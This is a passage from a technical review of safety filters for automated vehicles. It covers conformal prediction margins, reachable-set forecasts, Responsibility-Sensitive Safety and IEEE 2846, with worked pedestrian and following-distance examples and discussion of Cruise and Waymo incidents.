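The margin is wider for a poor predictor than for a good one, but the probability that it covers the prediction error is the same. A miss rate $\delta$ of 5% requires at least 19 calibration trajectories, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. If the number of trajectories $n$ is smaller than that, the required rank exceeds $n$ and the margin is infinite.

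The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that engineers normally have only one set and use it for every later forecast. With 199 errors in each set, about one set in a hundred gives a margin that covers less than 91% of new trajectories. Engineers can correct for this by choosing a smaller $\delta$.

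### High coverage that leaves out the danger

The guarantee holds on average across road users, but not necessarily for any particular kind of behaviour. Suppose one in 50 pedestrians waiting at a kerb steps out, and the predictor forecasts that all of them will stay. Those who stay shift by up to 0.4 m. Those who step out walk at 1.5 m/s and are 4.5 m from their forecast position after 3 s.

Of 199 recorded pedestrians, about 195 stay and four step out. The four who step out produce the largest errors, so the 190th smallest error, which sets the margin, comes from someone who stayed and is at most 0.4 m. Among the next 10,000 pedestrians, about 9,500 of the 9,800 who stay remain inside their regions, but none of the 200 who step out do. Coverage is therefore 95%, as guaranteed. The pedestrian in the kerb example stands 2 m outside the car's path, so a 0.4 m margin would leave that path clear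 and the filter would approve the same plan as before.

Setting $\delta$ to 1% raises the rank to 198 and the margin to 4.5 m. The region then includes the step, but the regions around pedestrians who are only waiting also include the car's path, so the car has to slow down for all of them. A separate margin for people who step out would fix this only if the filter could identify them in advance.

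### The margin inside a controller

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put such margins into a predictive controller. For each future time $t$, the planned position $x_t$ has to satisfy

$$\lVert x_t-\hat y_t\rVert\ge b+C,$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the forecast position and $b$ is the clearance the vehicle must keep. If the forecast is wrong by no more than $C$, the true distance is at least $b$. With a clearance of 1 m and a margin of 0.8 m, the controller plans to stay 1.8 m from the forecast position. The predictor can be any model, and the simulated tests included a mobile robot and a self-driving car.

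Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that their regions may be too large because they add up the chances of a miss at several time steps in their proof. If a total miss chance of 5% is split evenly over 20 steps, each step is allowed 0.25%. Calibrating for that level takes at least 399 trajectories and puts each margin near the largest error recorded. Taking the largest error along the whole path, as in the procedure above, avoids the addition but gives the first half second of the forecast the same margin as the last. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) divide each error by a typical error for its time step before taking the largest, so the region grows with the horizon.

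All these guarantees hold only while the controller can find a path, and they don't cover the fallback manoeuvre it needs when it can't.

### A new margin changes the encounters

Adding a margin changes how the robot drives, and therefore how people move around it, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The new encounters are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies. This can happen even if the planner does not rely on others yielding.

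Binny and Dixit's answer is to repeat the calibration. They run the controller with the current margin $q$, record a new set of encounters, compute a new margin $\hat q$ from them, and install a blend of the two:

$$q_{\text{next}}=(1-\gamma)\,q+\gamma\,\hat q.$$

They stop when the margin hardly changes. The robot is then encountering the behaviour the margin was calibrated on, so the guarantee applies again.

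The margin and the robot's behaviour affect each other, and the procedure is certain to settle if the resulting changes shrink with every round. Binny and Dixit justify the assumption that a small change in the margin has only a limited effect on behaviour, but for controllers whose plans change smoothly with the margin. Plans for avoiding a person often change abruptly, because a slightly wider margin can make a robot pass on the left instead of the right.

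The tests of the method used simulated vehicles that started on a circle and had to reach points roughly opposite. Each forecast extended one second ahead. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle test, but all of them did in the three-vehicle test. A miss is a position outside its region, and a success is a run that reaches the goal within 30 s without a collision.

| | Two vehicles: collisions | Misses (target 15%) | Successes | Three vehicles: collisions | Misses (target 10%) | Successes |
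|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeatedly, with the predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration produced a margin that was far too wide with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. The same calibration made the margin too narrow with three vehicles. Misses were then four times as common as intended, though few of them led to a collision.

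Repeated calibration brought the misses close to their target, but with three vehicles they stayed slightly above it unless the predictor was also retrained. The margins in that case had settled when the procedure stopped after four rounds, but they started to change again when Binny and Dixit let it continue.

The larger difficulty for street use is that the guarantee applies only once the margin has settled. With three vehicles and retraining, the first margin failed to cover 71% of positions, and 5.8% of runs ended in a collision. Calibrating a car on the street would expose real people to those early rounds, which are harmless in a simulator.

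### Allowing for the next change in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe, including the early ones. Before they install a new margin, they add an allowance for how much people's behaviour could change in response to it. Let $q$ be the margin measured under the old driving plan $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The next margin has to satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}}\ge q+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert,$$

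where $\beta$ limits how far a pedestrian's path can move for a given change in the car's commands. The new plan itself depends on the new margin, so they also assume a limit on how much the plan changes for each metre of margin. Multiplying the two limits gives a number $\kappa$. When the measured margin is smaller than the current one, and $\kappa$ is below 1, the smallest safe choice is

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa\,r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}.$$

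If the car starts with a margin of 2 m, measures 1 m, and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the next margin is 1.33 m. The extra 0.33 m covers whatever pedestrians might do differently when the margin shrinks by 0.67 m.

In a simulated encounter, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the predictor was deliberately designed to omit this reaction. The target was 90% coverage, with 1,000 runs per round. The robust margin shrank from its conservative starting value to about 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. With a method that simply adopted each newly measured margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. Margins from a single calibration, at about 0.54 m, also gave nearly zero coverage.

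A second test put the margin into a control barrier function that protected a simulated quadcopter flying among five others. The margin started at 8 m. The first calibration measured about 1.31 m, and with $\kappa=0.6$ the formula gives a margin of 3.82 m for the next round. By the fifth update the margin had fallen to about 1.02 m. There were no collisions under this method or the simpler ones, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other quadcopters being trained to avoid collisions. Their proof that the margin settles requires $\kappa<1/3$, so it does not cover this test, but their proof of safety in each round has no such limit.

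That proof needs a starting margin already known to be safe and a valid $\beta$. A valid $\beta$ is unlikely to exist for human reactions. A pedestrian may cross if the car is doing 29 km/h but wait if it is doing 30, so a tiny change in driving can move her path by several metres. Even for smooth reactions, $\beta$ can become too large to use because it contains a sum over the time steps. For a 50-step encounter, the sum is 50 if differences in the pedestrian's position do not grow by themselves, and about 1,160 if they grow by 10% per step. Engineers can estimate $\beta$ from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate.

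### Synthetic errors for a changed environment

Road users also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as fog or heavier traffic. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the vehicle can measure a quantity that tracks the change, such as visibility or traffic density. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate the forecast errors typical of each value of that quantity. On the road, the vehicle measures the current value, generates several hundred synthetic errors, and sets its error margin from them.

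Synthetic errors may differ from real ones, so the method adds a further allowance based on the estimated distance between the two distributions. Estimating this distance requires some data from the new environment. If none is available, Rahaman and colleagues use data from the most similar environments they have already seen.

The simulation placed a car in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and shifted the obstacles' destinations sideways in steps to create ten environments. The diffusion model trained on data from five of these and had not seen the other five. When the car planned once and then followed its plan, a margin calibrated in the original environment often led to safety violations. A margin calibrated on synthetic errors without the extra allowance also led to some. With the allowance, the car was almost always safe, and coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments.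 Continual replanning prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so part of the safety came from feedback rather than the margin.

The five new environments lay between or just beside environments the model had trained on, so this was a mild test. Computation time is also a concern. The controller alone took about 42 ms per step, but generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors brought the total to up to half a second, in a simulation with 125 ms steps. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m in half a second. Since fog and traffic density change slowly, a vehicle could perhaps compute the margin in the background to avoid slowing the steering and braking loop.

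The method can't account for behaviour that the measured quantity doesn't reflect, such as one pedestrian looking at her phone. Rahaman and colleagues also leave for future work any changes that the robot's own driving causes.

### Margins that adapt during the drive

Consecutive forecast errors in one drive are not exchangeable, because a road user who has just surprised the predictor is likely to do so again. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, therefore adjust the margin as errors come in. The usual update changes the working miss rate $\delta_t$ after each observation:

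$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the road user left the region and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\delta_t$, which widens the next margin, and each success narrows it slightly. Over a long run the share of misses approaches $\delta$ whatever people do, since a long series of misses would make the margin infinite.

This correction comes too late for the pedestrian at the kerb. With $\gamma=0.01$ and the same 199 recorded errors, each miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0095, so it takes three in a row to raise the rank from 190 to 196, where the margin jumps from at most 0.4 m to 4.5 m. With a filter cycle of 0.3 s, the brake command comes 0.9 s after she sets off, and the car hits her at about 11.9 m/s. A larger $\gamma$ adjusts the margin faster but makes it swing widely in ordinary traffic.

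The long-run guarantee would still hold. A car that never brakes for her reaches her after 1.7 s, or 17 checks at ten checks per second. If all 17 are wrong and the other 983 of 1,000 checks are correct, the miss rate is 1.7%, below a 5% target. Rahaman and colleagues point out more generally that a guarantee averaged over time does not ensure safety at any given moment. Such a guarantee suits a robot that can recover from small errors better than a car whose errors are concentrated in one encounter.

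Several designs build on the feedback rule. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) pairs adaptive margins for nearby movements with a separate planner for long routes. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the adaptive regions to block unsafe actions while the robot plans under uncertainty. Both designs are still vulnerable to a sudden first miss.

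*Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) applies a wider margin only to road users whose behaviour has departed from the training data. The wider margin covers every error distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded one. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) instead switches to a safe fallback controller in unfamiliar conditions. Switching seems sounder when the size of the shift in behaviour is unknown, but both designs have to detect the unusual behaviour while there is still room to act.

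### Certifying the filter where its inference works

Conformal methods can also test a finished filter as a whole. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, does this for BeliefSF, a safety filter that takes into account what the robot currently believes about the other person. BeliefSF plays the same game as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but the set $D$ of moves allowed to the opponent shrinks as the robot learns. If $b(\theta)$ is the probability the robot gives to a type of person $\theta$, and $D_\theta$ contains the moves open to that type, the filter uses

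$$D(b)=\bigcup_{\theta:\;b(\theta)\ge\epsilon_\theta}D_\theta.$$

It ignores every type whose probability is below the threshold $\epsilon_\theta$.

In Hu's simulated example, a person is crossing a road, and the car has to infer whether they are walking or riding a Segway and which of nine points they are heading for. The pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s along one axis and the rider at up to 8 m/s, so ruling out the rider makes the game much easier for the car. The car updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the filter also accounts for the information the car will gain later in the encounter.

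The opponent was trained to cause collisions, and it learned to deceive the car by moving in ways that kept the car's beliefs close to even. Over 1,000 trials, BeliefSF kept the car safe in 94.3% and let it finish its task in 99.8%. A filter that ignored beliefs kept the car safe in 77.7% and let it finish in 37.6%. This second filter was more cautious, so its lower safety rate is odd, but both filters were neural-network approximations because the full problem, with 18 state variables, is too large to solve exactly.

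To certify a filter like this, engineers simulate $N$ encounters and count the failures $k$. They then find a failure rate $\epsilon$ high enough that seeing so few failures would be very unlikely:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom Ni\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

The true failure rate is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$. Hu ran 20,000 encounters with $\beta=10^{-5}$, and the car failed in 438, which certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34%. The car's inference was wrong if the person made a move the filter had ruled out. This happened in only 475 encounters, but 338 of them ended in failure. When the inference was right, the failure rate was about 0.5%.

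The standard remedy is to require a larger safety value before the filter trusts any situation, which also restricts the car where its inference works well. Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starting situations to predict where the inference would fail, and certified the filter only in the remaining region. In 20,000 new encounters from that region, the car failed 107 times, for a certified safety of 99.21%. In 101 of those failures, the inference was wrong and the classifier had not predicted it. Hu's method rejected fewer encounters than the standard remedy at the same certified safety.

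The certificate doesn't cover the 4.67% of situations that the classifier rejected in a separate test. For these, Hu proposes handing control to a human driver or switching to a more conservative filter that is certified for the situation. A driverless car has only the second option, and it can't avoid a rejected situation when the person is already in the road.

The certificate also assumes that the filter's interventions don't change how people behave. Binny and Dixit, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, try to remove this assumption. The certificate applies only to the one simulated opponent that Hu used. Hu expects less hostile people to cause no more failures, which is reasonable for people who move as the model allows. But someone who sprints across at 4 m/s fits neither of the model's types, because the pedestrian type can't move that fast and the rider type can't move in that direction.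 The filter would rule out that movement from the start, and none of the 20,000 simulated encounters would have included it.

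## Worst-case forecasts and the assumptions that limit them

A filter can also allow for every movement a road user could physically make, instead of relying on recorded behaviour. A reachable set contains every position a road user could reach by a given time. A filter that keeps the vehicle out of these sets can miss a threat only if someone exceeds the limits used to compute them. At full size, the sets would stop a car from driving normally, so engineers shrink them with assumptions about what people will do, and these assumptions are themselves forecasts that can be wrong.

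### Building a reachable set

Suppose a pedestrian at position $p_0$ can move in any direction at up to $v_{\max}$. After $t$ seconds she must be somewhere in the disc

$$R(t)=\{p:\lVert p-p_0\rVert\le v_{\max}t\}.$$

A limit $a$ on her acceleration gives another disc, with radius $\tfrac12at^2$, around the point she would reach by keeping her present velocity. She has to be in both discs, so the forecast is their overlap.

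For a car in a lane, the two ends of the set come from full acceleration and full braking. A car at speed $v$ that can accelerate at $a$ and brake at $b$ will be between

$$vt-\tfrac12bt^2\quad\text{and}\quad vt+\tfrac12at^2$$

metres further along, until it could have stopped. After that the near end stays at $v^2/(2b)$. At 15 m/s, with $a$ at 3 m/s² and $b$ at 8 m/s², the set is 5.5 m long after one second and 44 m long after three, not counting the car itself.

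A computer calculates these sets at separate moments. A car at 15 m/s moves 4.5 m between checks 0.3 s apart, so it could pass through a person without overlapping the person's set at either check. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) prevents this by drawing one rectangle around the sets for each pair of consecutive steps. It also enlarges each set by the shape of the automated car, which reduces the car to a point in the check. For cars that might change lanes, it adds placeholder sets in the neighbouring lanes.

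### Checking the fallback manoeuvre

Because the reachable sets grow so quickly, a filter can't usefully check a plan many seconds long. Technical University of Munich's *ford trajectory verification* describes a project with Ford in which the filter checks only the first part of the planned path and a fail-safe trajectory that continues from it and brings the car into a safe state. If this combined path enters a reachable set, the car follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed the check, as Römer and colleagues' robot arm did.

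That older trajectory is still safe because, from her new position, a pedestrian who keeps to her limits can reach only places that were already in the old reachable set. The region she might occupy at a given future moment can therefore shrink from one cycle to the next but never grow, which the proof by Batkovic and colleagues requires.

### What the full set costs at the kerb

Take the pedestrian 2 m from the car's path again, with brakes that act after 0.3 s and then slow the car at 6 m/s². Suppose she can cross at 2 m/s, so she reaches the path after one second. A car at speed $v$ gets past her first if it is less than $v\times1$ metres away when she sets off. Beyond that distance it has to stop, so it always has a way out only if

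$$0.3v+\frac{v^2}{12}\le v,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v\le12\,(1-0.3)=8.4\text{ m/s}.$$

This treats the car as a point and assumes that the filter reacts the moment she moves. Other limits on her movement give very different speeds:

| What the pedestrian may do | Earliest arrival in the path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight across at 1.5 m/s | 1.33 s | 12.4 m/s |
| Walk straight across at 2 m/s | 1.0 s | 8.4 m/s |
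| Move at 2 m/s in any direction | 1.0 s | 4.9 m/s |
| Run straight across at 4.6 m/s | 0.43 s | 1.6 m/s |
| Start from rest, gaining 2 m/s² up to 2 m/s | 1.5 s | 14.4 m/s |

The original kerb example gave a speed of 8.8 m/s, lower than the 12.4 m/s here, because it allowed up to 0.3 s for the filter's next cycle. The same allowance reduces 8.4 m/s to 4.8 m/s.

The running speed is the maximum for a jaywalker in one of the studies collected by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a standards body. The IEEE (2022) slides also list a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A pedestrian running that fast would reach the vehicle's path before the brakes acted, so no driving speed would be safe. Assuming a limit on the pedestrian's acceleration instead permits a driving speed of 14.4 m/s (52 km/h). That limit is reasonable for someone standing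 still, but a jogger who turns off the pavement is already at full speed.

### Removing illegal movements

Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, argues that a car that allows for every physically possible movement can't pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, since that vehicle could always swerve across, while planning only around the most likely movements may cause a crash when somebody does something else. He proposes forecasting every movement that traffic rules allow. The filter must then account for another driver braking as hard as possible, accelerating fully or changing lanes abruptly, but not for one driving at 120 km/h in a town.

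SPOT, a software tool by Koschi and Matthias Althoff, makes forecasts of this kind by starting from the physical sets and removing movements that break traffic rules. The forbidden area has to be removed from each set, along with any positions a driver can reach only by crossing it. If a no-passing sign applies, for example, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry can only get in front of it by crossing into the forbidden lane, so the space ahead of the lorry has to be removed too. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) compares removing only the forbidden area with removing both on a road with such a sign, and keeps only positions that a driver can reach by driving legally throughout.

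These researchers use "legal safety" to mean that a car avoids collisions with everyone who drives or walks legally. This guarantees that the car won't cause accidents, though it may still be involved in them. Koschi contrasts legal safety with passive safety, which only requires the vehicle to be at rest when a collision happens. Passive safety may suit a slow robot, but a car can satisfy it by stopping where others can't avoid hitting it.

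In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) built a filter that checks for legal safety while the car drives and supplies a fallback when a plan fails. They tested it on critical scenes from recorded city traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. This result follows partly from the design, since the filter rejects every plan that fails its own check, but the test also showed that the filter had a usable fallback each time. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, the transport researcher Benjamin Heydecker described the guarantee as covering "certain specified road and traffic environments".

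Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports over a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series. The pedestrians and other vehicles in the driving experiments were simulated. He also studied how often the filter intervened in recordings of dense city traffic and concluded that it did not make the car overly conservative. In a user study with adaptive cruise control, people felt significantly safer and more comfortable with the filter.

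However, tests on recorded traffic understate the problems a conservative filter causes, because a recorded driver can't lose patience with the automated car and cut in, or fail to brake when it brakes. Koschi's method for finding the last moment at which the car can still avoid a collision raises the same difficulty, because a filter that waits until then intervenes less often but makes each intervention harder for following drivers to handle.

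### A minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of minimum distances and required responses, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to prove safety because testing can't establish the level they aim for. Checking for a rate of one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after every software change.

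The simplest RSS rule is for following another car. The car ahead, at speed $v_f$, brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$, so it travels at least $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$ before stopping. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and may be accelerating at up to $a$ in that time. It covers

$$v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2$$

metres before it starts to brake, and its speed has risen to $v_r+a\rho$. If it then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, it needs at most another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/(2b_{\min})$ to stop.

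The rule assumes that the car behind brakes no harder than the car ahead. Once their speeds are equal, the car ahead is therefore the slower one from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. So the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end, and the starting gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

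If this is negative, the required gap is zero. For two cars at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead,

$$d_{\min}=7.5+0.375+34.03-14.06\approx27.8\text{ m}.$$

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must respond as described and keep braking until the gap is long enough again. As long as the assumptions hold, it can never hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this proof with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step, and carried the result over to executable code. The proof covers only movement along the lane.

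The assumed braking rates decide how much road each car takes up. If every car is 4.5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap at 15 m/s, one lane carries:

| Assumption | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s², car behind at 4 m/s² | 27.8 m | 1,670 |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 10 m/s², car behind at 4 m/s² | 30.7 m | 1,540 |
| Car ahead can stop instantly, car behind brakes at 4 m/s² | 41.9 m | 1,160 |
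| Both can brake at 8 m/s² | 10.8 m | 3,520 |

Raising the assumed braking of the car ahead from 8 m/s² to the full worst case reduces the lane's capacity by 30%. But an assumption that is too mild can cause crashes. If a following car keeps a 27.8 m gap and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the following car could hit it at 4.7 m/s despite obeying the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

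Other drivers are also more likely to pull into a long gap. If one pulls into the middle of the 27.8 m gap at the same speed, 11.7 m remains, and the rule makes the car brake to about 11.5 m/s. In heavy traffic this could happen repeatedly. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is at fault, but the braking still affects the people behind the car.

RSS lets a car rely on others to some extent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful driver may change lanes only if nobody has to adjust, because a car following that rule would block traffic. Yet in the earlier merging example, where a car enters at 10 m/s in front of a driver doing 20 m/s, the RSS formula with the same braking values requires a gap of 62 m. A filter that assumed the driver behind would hold a constant speed needed 25 m. The RSS distance is longer because the merging car might brake hard straight after entering,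 and the driver behind must still be able to stop comfortably.

RSS also uses an ordinary forecast when another driver doesn't respond as its rules require. The car must then try to evade the collision, provided it can do so without causing another. To plan the evasion, it assumes that the other driver will keep the same acceleration, and that a braking driver will remain stopped after coming to a halt.

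### A standard list of assumptions

IEEE 2846, published in 2022, is a standard for the assumptions behind worst-case forecasts. It requires developers to consider what is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The standard lists the quantities to bound in several common situations. When a car drives behind another road user, the developer has to assume a maximum braking rate for that road user. When it drives next to one, the list includes the other road user's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time.

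The requirements use symbolic limits, such as $v^{\text{lat}}(t)\le v^{\text{lat}}_{\max}$, and the developer supplies the numbers. In early 2022, IEEE could cite only two assumptions already in regulation. Germany let developers assume that a vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², and international rules for lane-keeping systems treated any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency.

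A later guide, described by IEEE (2024), covers how to choose the values, update them as a situation develops and validate the choice. IEEE's working group states that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. This caution is warranted because a developer could use the published measurements to defend a maximum pedestrian speed of either 2 or 4.6 m/s, and in the kerb table, moving from the lower value to the higher one reduces the car's safe speed from 8.4 to 1.6 m/s.

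### Crossing in mid-block

These approaches give different results for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb between junctions. A purely physical set includes her step, so the car slows down. Koschi's set of acceptable movements includes walking across a road but not running, so it covers a step at 1.5 m/s but not a sprint at 4 m/s. If a developer instead coded a rule that pedestrians must give way to cars there, the set would exclude the step too, and the filter would fail to account for her crossing, as the predictor did in the Tempe crash.

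Koschi's method stops applying a traffic rule to anyone seen breaking it, so he claims that violations don't compromise safety. That holds only if the filter detects the violation early enough. In the kerb example, which has a 0.3 s cycle, the filter would widen the pedestrian's set one cycle after her first step, and the car would still hit her at 5.7 m/s.

Under RSS, the answer depends on who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that on some roads with pavements, cars need not allow for somebody suddenly running into the road. If a person steps out at a safe distance, the car must brake. If she steps out closer than that and is hit, the car isn't responsible. With the braking values used above, the safe distance from someone standing in the path is 41.9 m, so she would be responsible for a collision if she stepped out 25 m ahead of the car.

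Even on a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, RSS may not slow the car beforehand. For a standing pedestrian, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². She moves 25 cm while responding and 25 cm while stopping, so the car must stay at least 50 cm away from her. The pedestrian at the kerb is 2 m from the car's path, well beyond that distance. The 50 cm limit assumes that she will notice the car and stop, which someone looking at a phone doesn't do.

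The IEEE 2846 scenario for people crossing describes those who are on the road in or near a crosswalk, or who are entering one. Its scenario for driving alongside other road users assumes that they stay on a path that doesn't cross the car's. IEEE doesn't present its scenarios as complete, and mid-block crossings are reasonably foreseeable by its own definition, since Uber's test drivers met them routinely. But a developer could satisfy the listed scenarios and still give little thought to mid-block crossings.

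### Going straight on from a turn lane

The driver in Cruise's left-turn crash broke two rules, by speeding and by leaving a turn-only lane. The speeding is easier to handle. For example, a robotaxi might need 2.4 s to clear the lane when an oncoming vehicle is 40 m away. If the filter assumes that the vehicle obeys the 25 mph limit, it predicts that the vehicle will travel at most 27 m in that time and approves the turn. At its real speed of 18 m/s, the vehicle would travel 43 m. Because the sensors measure speed directly, a filter like Koschi's can stop applying the speed-limit assumption to that driver before the robotaxi commits to the turn.

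The turn-only lane is harder, because until the last moment a driver who intends to go straight looks like one who intends to turn. A filter that relies on the lane marking removes the straight path from the forecast. The vehicle's speed may later reveal the error. If the vehicle hasn't started to slow by about 21 m from the corner, it can no longer make the turn, so no legal movement remains and the forecast set is empty. The filter should then restore the straight path, but the vehicle is only 1.2 s from the corner. This warning helps a robotaxi that hasn't yet entered the lane, but it comes too late for one already stopped there.

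RSS does better here because a car has to satisfy the rules for every possible route when another driver's route is unknown. A car turning left without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other route. If the straight path had counted as possible, the robotaxi would have had to wait. Under IEEE 2846, developers should also expect drivers at junctions who violate the right of way. Both protect well in this case, as long as the map doesn't rule out the straight path because of an arrow painted on the road.

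### People the sensors can't see

Computing a reachable set requires a starting position, which is unknown for anyone hidden behind a parked van. Koschi's method therefore places phantom objects, which are hypothetical road users, at every relevant edge of the area the sensors can see. Batkovic and colleagues' virtual pedestrian behind a wall was a small example of this.

How much the car must slow down depends on how closely it passes the hiding place. If its path is 1 m from a row of parked cars, a child running out at 3 m/s reaches the path in a third of a second. With the same brakes as in the kerb example, the highest safe speed is then 0.4 m/s, so a strict filter would make the car crawl past every such row. If the filter allows only for walking at 1.5 m/s, the highest safe speed is 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h.

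Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by letting the car assume that hidden vehicles don't exceed some speed, so that it can edge into a junction beside a building. The car may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not jump into the road. The IEEE standard's scenario for hidden road users concerns junctions, and calls for bounds on those users' acceleration, braking and heading.

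On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA said she ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, and the child got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead (Land Line, 2026, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*). The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

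Waymo said that its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It added that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The faster reaction was a benefit, since an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the comparison assumes that both cars were already going 17 mph when she appeared, so it leaves out whether a careful driver would have passed the queue more slowly.

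The car was close to stopping in time, even if its real braking figures differ from those in the kerb example. With that example's brakes, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 6.5 m, and a car that had been going only 1 mph slower could have stopped in that distance.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 29 January and is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the school and the children present, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*. That question is close to the question of what the software should have assumed about people it couldn't see. The agency is also looking at speed limits and at what the car did after the impact. The NTSB's separate investigation was still open on 10 March 2026, and its preliminary findings don't identify a cause.

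### Research prototypes and company use

Car companies have been involved in this work for years. BMW helped fund Pek's research and provided the test car, Ford worked with the Technical University of Munich, and Mobileye developed RSS. The group that wrote IEEE 2846 included vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and mobility services, and IEEE lists an amendment from 2025. These are signs of sustained interest, but they don't establish that any of these companies was running a worst-case filter beside a learned predictor on public roads in 2025 or 2026, though a company can run one without publishing it.

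Recent research combines the two kinds of forecast. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to choose driving actions and checks them with reachable sets. The car must stay clear of everywhere the vehicle ahead could legally go, and a safe-distance rule also uses that vehicle's most likely movement. If that prediction is wrong, the car may follow too closely, but the collision check still applies. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) narrows reachable sets by direction of travel and recomputes them at every update, and the planner steers around them.

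A prototype from Munich illustrates how much work remains before such a filter can go into a production car. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) put a supervisor for planned trajectories on a separate processor from the main driving computer, so that manufacturers could certify this small program to the highest automotive safety level and leave the complicated planner uncertified. In 800 consecutive checks, the supervisor took 1.1 ms on average and never more than 1.2 ms. The faster main computer averaged 0.17 ms but once took 1.5 ms, so its timing was less predictable.

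Those times don't include a collision check. The supervisor used limits on acceleration and steering to test whether the car could physically follow the path, but the small processor couldn't also handle a full check against reachable sets. Moller and colleagues planned a simpler test for overlapping rectangles. Their design also takes its list of road users and their forecasts from the main driving software. Unless the supervisor computes its own reachable sets, it will also miss a threat that the learned forecast misses.
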